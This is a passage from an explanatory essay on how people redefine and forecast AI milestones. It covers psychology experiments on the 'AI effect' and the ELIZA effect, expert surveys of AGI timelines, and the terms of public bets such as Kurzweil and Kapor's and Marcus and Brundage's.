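The best-known experimental test of this idea is *The AI Effect* (2023), in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported five studies with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts how they got the idea for the research when the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. People who discussed such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

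Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. They expected people to see the other ten as distinctively human. These were having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, morality, spirituality, desires, happiness, love, a personality and relationships. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. Humans scored higher on all 20, slightly on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

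In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half of them one called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that these readers would rate the shared attributes lower, but they didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature".

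The remaining studies tested other explanations, such as whether any non-human thing that people think of in human terms would have the same effect, or whether participants guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. In the last study, the researchers simply told people that AI was improving. Monin said the ratings of distinctive attributes rose every time. That makes the effect fairly dependable, but not necessarily large. An experiment with about 400 people in each group will usually detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice in conversation.

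Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from the one McCorduck and Tesler described. Participants changed what they called essential to being *human*. They could say, without contradiction, that love matters more to being human than they had thought and that a machine is highly intelligent. Santoro and Monin did not ask them to define intelligence, say what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, or forecast when one would. The ratings for logic also did not fall, as they should have if people responded to AI by deciding that logic was never a mark of the mind.

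The participants also gave their answers before ChatGPT made language models familiar, as Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Monin has suggested that the effect is probably now happening on a much larger scale, but he and Santoro also ask in the summary whether people will get used to AI and stop reacting. We can't tell from the five studies which has happened.

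### Later and earlier experiments on redefinition

*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) anticipated Santoro and Monin's main result. The researchers first found that a Go champion's defeat by AI threatened people's view of rationality as a human strength. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely than others to treat traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as better in humans. Both teams explain their results by social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others, so a group that loses its lead in one respect can start to value another more highly.

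In a newer study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the drop in shared traits that Santoro and Monin had looked for. They ran three experiments in China with 920 people on "agency", which covers abilities such as planning, communication and thought. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All three groups then rated seven of these abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

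The average rating was 4.65 among people who had read about highly capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. The gap between the first two groups was nearly half a standard deviation. Ratings were again lower after the text about capable robots in a second experiment, with 350 people. Those who read that text also agreed more strongly that robots were blurring the boundary with humans, by 5.10 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale. Xu and colleagues concluded from this and a third experiment that the threat to human distinctiveness explained the change.

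Their scale makes that conclusion doubtful, because a single question covers both humans and robots. Someone might rate planning's importance for humans at 6 out of 7 both before and after reading about capable robots, but raise its importance for robots from 2 to 5. Their answer on the combined scale should then move towards robots, although their view of humans hasn't changed. Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone and found no drop. The different questions may explain the conflict, but so may the years between the studies or the participants' countries.

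Research on creativity is closer to the dispute over AI, because people argue about whether machines are creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) examines how people use the word and finds suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a trend towards calling AI creative. Such a trend would be the opposite of the AI effect, because people would be extending the word to machines as the machines improve. But the paper also argues for a definition of creativity that includes AI. A large body of text also can't show whether any one writer has changed their mind, and some of the change may come from how companies promote AI.

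The paper also describes "denialist" philosophers, who insist that only a conscious being acting intentionally can be creative. Rejecting a machine's poem on those grounds is goalpost-moving only if they used to judge creativity by the poem alone.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) varied whether people thought a piece of creative work came from AI or from a human peer. Those who thought it came from AI felt more confident about their own ability at the same task. They seem to have taken the AI less seriously as a rival. But this doesn't show that they had changed what they meant by creativity, since they may have rated machines below people all along.

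### The ELIZA effect

People can also credit machines with too much understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, introduced ELIZA, the old chatbot in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here," ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" Weizenbaum was alarmed that users began to believe the program understood them. The tendency to see more understanding in a program than its workings justify became known as the ELIZA effect.

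The original evidence for the ELIZA effect is no better than the evidence for the AI effect. It consists largely of Weizenbaum's own stories. His daughter Miriam later criticised the one about his secretary, saying he had mistaken the secretary's need to express her feelings for stupidity. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse the program, so they may have been playing along rather than fooled.

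In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues gave 2,702 people short descriptions of AI systems. Participants saw more of a mind in the systems described as sentient. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a review of such research, reports that people generally attribute more of a mind to machines that look more human. At least one study found that this effect begins only about halfway along the scale from mechanical to human appearance, when the machine has features such as eyes and a nose.

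Survey answers are harder to interpret. The encyclopedia article *AI anthropomorphism* cites a 2024 sample in which two-thirds of American adults thought ChatGPT was possibly conscious on some level. "Possibly" and "on some level" make it easy to agree. The article also says other research found that the public still considers AI consciousness fairly unlikely.

The ELIZA effect and the AI effect can occur in the same person. According to the review, people don't always realise they are attributing a mind to a machine. Someone might thank a chatbot and worry about offending it, then tell a researcher that it's only predicting text. The ELIZA effect should show up mostly in how people behave during a conversation, and the AI effect in what they say when asked to judge an achievement.

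### When humanlike machines make people seem less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that humanlike machines can lower people's view of other people. They explain this by assimilation, the tendency to judge a group by an example that seems to belong to it. Thinking about one politician in a scandal, for instance, lowers people's trust in politicians generally. When a machine seems to have feelings, people place it closer to humans but still think it has less of a mind than a person, so it lowers their view of humans.

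In the table, higher dehumanisation scores mean that participants saw people in general as more mechanical, cold or unsophisticated.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions: 3.04 after dancing, 2.64 after parkour (out of 7) |
| 2, comparable robot | 451 in all of Study 2 | The same videos, with a description of a rescue robot | Dehumanisation: 3.32 after dancing, 2.99 after parkour |
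| 2, superhuman robot | | The same, but the robot also had X-ray and infrared vision | Dehumanisation: 2.83 after dancing, 3.16 after parkour |
| 3 | 651 | A program for therapy, medical diagnosis or survey analysis | Dehumanisation: 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 |
| 4 | 280 | An article praising AI's emotional skills, or one stressing their limits | Humanness of an average person: 77.8 after praise, 83.4 after limits (out of 100) |
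| 5 | 331 | A virtual assistant that adapts to customers' feelings, or one that summarises their details | Donated a bonus to help human staff: 37% with the first, 50% with the second |

In the second and third studies, the effect depended on the kind of machine. The diagnosis program, which was clever but unemotional, didn't reliably lower people's view of humans, so the machine has to seem to have feelings. When the dancing robot also had X-ray vision, it raised people's view of humans instead. Kim and McGill think participants saw this robot as so unlike a person that they contrasted humans with it.

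In the fourth study, the gap between the humanness ratings of people and AI shrank by about 20 points, mostly because AI's rating rose by more than 14. People's rating fell by less than 6. But participants had read in the article that AI could "feel" emotions, so some may have believed it.

The researchers registered all five studies in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely. The differences are modest, though, and some of the measures are indirect. In the fourth study, for example, participants read about conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon gift card and a Costco one. Kim and McGill counted choosing the Amazon card as one sign of dehumanisation, but participants could also have chosen it because it was useful.

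These results don't contradict Santoro and Monin's, because a person can consider love more essential to being human and also think that the average stranger has less of it. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, anticipates both reactions. Robots may lead us to look for new traits that set us apart, or to see ourselves as more like machines. The disputed milestones in AI, such as chess, mathematics and programming, mostly involve thinking rather than feeling, so the third study gives little reason to expect assimilation after a machine passes one of them.

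### How to test for goalpost-moving directly

Comparing groups of people who are each asked only once can show that news about AI shifts opinions on average, but not that anyone abandoned a standard they had held. A direct test would ask the same people before and after a machine attempts a task. Beforehand, each participant would write down what the machine would have to do for them to call it intelligent, and whether success at this task would be enough. Participants should use their own definitions of intelligence, since researchers have never agreed on one.

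After the machine succeeds, the researchers would tell a random half of the participants about it and give the rest unrelated news. The achievement should be obscure enough that the second group won't hear of it elsewhere. Both groups would then answer the original questions again, worded exactly as before, because even experts answer differently when the wording changes.

The experiment needs the half that doesn't hear the news because people give inconsistent answers even when nothing has happened. Suppose 500 people in each half first say that success would be enough. Later, 150 of those who heard the news say it isn't, as do 90 of those who didn't. The news then accounts for about 60 of the 150 changes of mind, or 12% of the 500 people who heard it.

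Even those 60 people would not all have moved the goalposts. Some might have learned that the machine used a shortcut, which is a good reason to reject a proxy, and others might admit that they had changed their minds. The researchers should therefore ask everyone for their reasons, and whether their standard had changed, before showing them their first answers. People who demand more, give no new reason and insist that they always demanded it would fit the charge of goalpost-moving, though some might only have forgotten their first answers. To test for forgetting, the researchers could show a random half of each group their old answers before asking the questions again. If the people who saw their old answers then kept to their original standard, forgetting would be the likelier explanation.

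The same design could test whether developers narrow their definitions. Employees of AI companies would record what they would count as AGI, and some would later learn that their company's model had fallen just short of that standard. Researchers could then see whether those employees lowered the standard more often than colleagues who hadn't heard the result.

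## Surveys and collections of dated forecasts

In a survey, many experts forecast the same event, described in the same words. Surveys can show how much a forecast date depends on the definition in the question, and repeated surveys sometimes give clues about why a date has changed. But most experts answer only once and anonymously, so a survey can't show that any particular researcher moved the goalposts.

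### Michie's survey of 1972

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the earliest known survey of this kind in 1973. The year before, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence had said when they expected computing systems with adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the results, reports that 27% expected such systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

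The median answer was therefore between 20 and 50 years, probably a little over 40. Nearly three-quarters of these researchers thought human-level machines would take longer than the 20 years Simon allowed in 1960.

The most optimistic group had been proved wrong by 1992. The middle group's deadline passed in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whether that group was also wrong depends on what "adult human level" means. Chen and colleagues would say that machines reached it only slightly late, while their critics would say that machines still haven't. The phrase doesn't specify the tasks, cost or level of skill that could settle the matter. Michie also doesn't seem to have asked people how confident they were, so hesitant and confident answers counted equally.

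Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. Claims about what "the experts" expected in the 1980s and 1990s therefore rest on what individuals happened to say.

### Two questions from AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal and asks them about human-level machines in two ways.

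Some respondents forecast HLMI, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, "unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the full automation of labour, which is reached when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. Both questions, like Simon's technical forecast, concern feasibility rather than adoption by firms.

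The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the fourth round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It gives the 2022 round's date for HLMI as 2059, but Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart describe the 2023 round's date as thirteen years earlier than the previous one, which implies that the 2022 date was 2060. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth round until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had answered before GPT-5 or Astra existed, so 2042 is not researchers' current forecast.

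### Why the two dates conflict

Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation therefore can't come later than HLMI, and anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by then. In the researchers' combined forecast, full automation reaches a 50% chance only in 2098.

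The conflict was even more striking in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2066, five years after the date by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance.

Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counted 774 answers about full automation. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Each group would probably have given the other's dates if it had been asked the other's question.

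Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They call it a framing effect to the extent that both terms refer to the same event, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. Mowshowitz discusses the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

The word "task" may suggest something short and well specified, such as translating a page, while "occupation" may suggest the many loosely defined duties of a nurse or a judge. The order of the questions may also matter. People who forecast full automation were first asked about several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. AI Impacts could test this by first asking people who forecast HLMI the same questions. If their dates moved decades later, question order would largely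 explain the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

People may also read "every" loosely. Suppose a researcher thinks of 1,000 tasks and expects machines to master 990 of them by 2042 and the last ten by 2098. On a strict reading, HLMI and full automation both arrive in 2098. But if the researcher takes "every task" to mean "practically every task", HLMI arrives in 2042 and full automation in 2098, so the survey's two dates are consistent with a single view of the future. If this explanation is right, the HLMI date is a forecast of something closer to "most", as in OpenAI's charter.

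Whatever the explanation, asking about occupations instead of tasks made a difference of 56 years in a single month. By comparison, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

### How the answers become one date

The method of combining the answers also matters. Some respondents give the year by which they expect a 50% chance, while others give the chance they expect by a stated year. Each person supplies only three points. Tom Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that the analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

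Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 60%, 50% and 10%. The median date for a 50% chance is 2045, but the three probabilities average only 40%, so a forecast that averages them reaches 50% later. The same gap appeared in 2016, when the median individual answer for full automation was 100 years and the combined forecast was about 120. Someone who compared the median answer from one round with the combined forecast from the next would find a shift of about 20 years even if no researcher had changed their answer.

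Respondents are also a selected group. For the fourth round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, underrepresenting them makes the combined date later.

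### A forecast with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

For this panel, AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs.

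The Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, but their median year was 2047.

Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but quoting 2050 without the condition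 makes the experts seem about seven years more optimistic.

A footnote to the Institute's report describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a profession is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. A journalist who copied the footnote would unknowingly attach the panel's date to a different event from the one it forecast.

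The question also concerns what the panel will say, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post announcing the panel, objected that the Institute had reported the result of an earlier question of this type as an ordinary probability, when it was a forecast of the panel's future opinion. After the criticism, the Institute reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and also certain that those panelists will be wrong.

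In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a much looser definition, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. With so few respondents, the first figure could easily be off by eight points.

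| Survey and term | Work covered | Human standard | Cost | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Lower than theirs | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Every occupation | Human workers | Lower than theirs | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 90th percentile in 2025 | Up to five times theirs | 2050, if before 2100 |
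| Cybernews, AGI | A wide range of intellectual tasks | A well-trained person | Not stated | About 2029 to 2031 |

The loosest definition has the earliest date, as expected, but the other dates don't follow the order their definitions would suggest. The Institute's panel set a high level of skill, but it left out physical work, ignored a tenth of the tasks and allowed the machine to be expensive. Its AGI is easier to build than HLMI in those respects, yet its date is eight years later, even before correcting for the condition. The panel also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, when models were far better. Differences between definitions are unlikely to explain the later date, so the panel was probably more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents.

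### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Studying forecasts from before these surveys means collecting predictions that people happened to publish. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the best-known collection in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012). It contained 257 statements about the future of AI, which contractors working with MIRI had helped to find. Many gave no date, but Armstrong and Sotala could read 95 as predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

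Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, they used that year. They used the midpoint of a range and the median date from a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for a machine weaker or stronger than a human, they used that date unadjusted. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they can mean either a range or a deadline.

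The coding makes the predictions comparable by ignoring differences in what people were predicting. The coder's judgement can also make a large difference. In 1965, I. J. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. A coder could treat this as a range with its midpoint in 1982, about 17 years ahead, or as a deadline 35 years ahead. Either way, it is counted as a forecast of human-level AI, although Good meant something well beyond that.

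Armstrong and Sotala found that experts disagreed considerably about when human-level AI would arrive, and that their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had already failed. They had expected expertise to help little, because people learn to predict well from quick feedback, and nobody has had feedback on the date of human-level AI. They also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, and found no evidence that they do.

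The collection gave some support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. More than a third of the predictions, but less than half, put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and this was the most common range among both experts and non-experts. The pattern could arise because the same people keep postponing their dates, as Good did when he guessed 20 years in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. It could also arise because new people keep making similar predictions as others give up on theirs, without anyone revising their own.

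In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If it had stayed at 45 years, the predicted date would have moved from 2061 to 2069, but it moved to 2042 instead. Still, the last two waits are between 15 and 25 years, as is the 24 years that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave in 2026, so anyone who looked only at recent surveys would conclude that the joke was still true.

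### Sixty-five forecasts from a few circles

Muehlhauser examined a version of the same collection with 65 individual forecasts and found it "not particularly diverse". The earliest AI scientists made five of them before 1971. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for 46 forecasts, or about 70%. Muehlhauser gives the remainder as 29, but it should be 19 if the total is 65.

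Kruel interviewed a mixed group, including a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist, but he asked them all roughly the same questions within about two years. Muehlhauser suggests that Kruel's interviews resemble a survey. They show what some people thought around 2011, but they can't show whether, over the decades, people kept expecting AI to be the same number of years away.

The futurists pose a different problem. If 18 people read one another's arguments and settle on similar dates, their forecasts are much closer to one opinion than to 18. The search may also have favoured futurists. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser thinks searchers who knew more people in machine learning might have found a rather different set of predictions.

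The collection has the fewest forecasts from the years that matter most for testing whether forecasters kept putting AI the same number of years away. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when it would match the brain's. They can't show whether other researchers in those years still thought AI was about twenty years away.

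These objections also weaken the finding about expertise. Some of the experts and non-experts in the collection belonged to the same circles, so their dates may be similar because they talked to one another. The similarity doesn't show that ordinary AI researchers, who never published a date, knew no more than anyone else.

### Why a forecast date changes

When the forecast date changes from one survey to the next, people may have learned something new, different people may have answered, or the question may have described a different event. Only a change in the question could involve moved goalposts, and only if someone presented the two questions as the same.

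All three changed between the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) and the first AI Impacts survey. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median date for an even chance of HLMI was around 2040 to 2050. The 2016 AI Impacts survey put that date at 2061, so the forecast seems to have moved more than a decade later in about four years. But Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as able to do *most* professions, while AI Impacts required it to do every task. A harder target should have a later date, but nobody can say how much of the shift this explains, because the respondents also differed.

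Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the definition stayed the same. New evidence is the obvious explanation, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the rounds, but AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from authors at two conferences to authors at six venues. AI Impacts acknowledges such differences between rounds in its *FAQ*. Comparing only authors from the original two conferences would remove most of this difficulty.

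The five-year shift between 2023 and December 2024 is smaller but easier to interpret, because the wording and the range of venues stayed the same. The respondents were different people, and the leading companies may have been publishing less, but having fewer of their researchers in the sample should have pushed the date later if those researchers expect earlier dates than others do. New evidence is therefore the most likely cause, though respondents may also have started to read "every task" differently after using chatbots at work.

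Forecasts for full automation are a much less reliable sign of changing opinion. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date moved almost thirty years later, while the date for HLMI hardly moved. It is hard to think of news that would delay one and not the other. A date more than a century away depends heavily on the curves that analysts fit to a few answers, and on the handful of respondents who expect full automation very late or never.

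The best way to rule out a change of respondents as the cause of a shift in forecasts is to ask the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 264 panelists, though it asked about AI's impact on society by 2040, not the date of AGI. Panelists rated the impact on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Since the people and the wording stayed the same, new evidence is the natural explanation for the changes, but it didn't persuade most participants to change their answers much.

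The experts had some reason to move further. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of tasks lasting 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours. Nobody disputed what the experts had predicted, because the forecast referred to a published measurement.

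New findings from METR later led the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, to revise its own dates. The group forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could have the best people in the world. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They kept the same milestone and named the evidence that had changed their minds,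 so readers can check the revision. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling mistakes.

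## How to write and judge an AI milestone

The AI Futures Project could revise its dates openly because it had already described the event it was forecasting. A few people have gone further and written detailed rules for settling a bet or forecast about machine intelligence. Even careful rules can give the wrong result, because a machine may satisfy the wording without having the ability the writers cared about, or have that ability and fail to meet the rules because of a minor detail.

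### Kurzweil and Kapor's bet

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Turing never fixed the length of the conversation or the skill of the judges, so the bet's rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), add these details.

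Each trial has three judges, three human "foils" and one computer. Every judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges then say whether each candidate is human or machine, and the computer has to convince at least two of the three that it is human. They also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both parts before the end of 2029.

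If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass the ranking part only nine times in sixteen, or 56%. A person in the computer's place would do no better, so one failure would be weak evidence against a machine.

The rules also don't say how many of a session's three or more trials the computer has to pass. Suppose it convinces each judge 30% of the time, the figure in Turing's forecast, and the judges decide independently. Ignoring the ranking, its chance of convincing at least two judges in a trial is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. If one success in three trials is enough, its chance of passing the session is 52%. If it has to succeed in all three, its chance is 1%. A committee with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two can set the required number, and should do so before the first session.

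Other clauses have aged badly. The rules exclude any judge or foil whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even an external computer. Read literally in 2026, that could disqualify almost any office worker, although the rule is presumably meant to keep people from using machine help during the test. Kurzweil and Kapor can change a rule if they agree that it is inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground could matter if a computer won by faking typing errors and slang, as the models with a persona did in Jones and Bergen's experiments. Kapor wrote in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate "at least as competently as a person", but he can't impose that reading alone while Kurzweil is available to object.

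Kurzweil's $20,000 bet on the Turing test is still open. He could have tried to claim victory in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the test, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. GPT-4.5's later success doesn't settle the bet either, because its conversations lasted minutes instead of hours.

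In September 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). On a related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was April 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030. Forecasters gave a 12% chance that an AI would pass the test Suleyman and Bhaskar proposed, turning $100,000 into $1 million, before 2030. Different people may have answered each question, but someone quoting a single figure as "the chance of human-level AI" could have reported 12% or 85%, depending on which question they chose.

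### Marcus and Brundage's bet

The ten tasks that Gary Marcus cited against Jensen Huang come from his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new film. 2. Answer questions about a new novel. 3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts. 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
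| Experts | 5. Write legal briefs without inventing cases. 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a non-expert's instructions |
| The most proficient people | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books. 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays. 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries. 10. Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A machine that completed every task in the first two rows would still need two from the third. Most people would score about four, so a machine could have general intelligence and still score below eight. Marcus and Brundage claim only that a score of eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. One reader commented under the post that success at task 7, 8 or 9 would show substantially more than they expected of AGI.

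Marcus would pay $2,000 if he lost and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so each risks little more than the choice of charity. This makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem.

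The bet relies much more on judgement than Kurzweil and Kapor's. A panel that both men accept will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if no company has attempted it, so a lack of commercial interest won't decide the bet, but the judges may have to rule on a system that nobody has built. They must also decide how much tailoring to accept, because the rules allow some but forbid using ten completely separate systems.

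Marcus and Brundage have been open about their changes. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and explained why. They also specified that the biographies and obituaries should match those in The New York Times, and softened the proof task after Daniel Litt questioned its structure. The revised proof task requires the machine to convert all of 20 papers correctly. A system that succeeded with 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of passing. The revision also lets the machine consult a limited number of extra pages, but lists the limit only as "TBA".

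As of late 2026, the bet is undecided, and recent achievements come close to some of its tasks without settling them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast got Astra to finish the puzzle game. The game stayed paused while the model thought, so about two hours of play took about 24 hours. The model also received its character's position as text or data along with screenshots. Portal is well known and dates from 2007, so the run is weak evidence about *new* games, and the rules of the bet don't say whether a machine may pause the game to think.

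Astra has also come close to the proof task. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the model converted its own arguments into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, but the bet requires a machine to convert other people's proofs. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus complained that OpenAI had supplied "a numerator without a denominator", because it didn't list the problems on which Astra had failed. His complaint applies to any task that a machine must do "reliably", because ten successes could have come from ten attempts or from a thousand.

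### Metaculus's two questions

In January 2020, Metaculus opened a question asking *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* It defined AGI as a single system that could pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could complete easily:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, the text-only award in the Loebner contest.
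- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas.
- Score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
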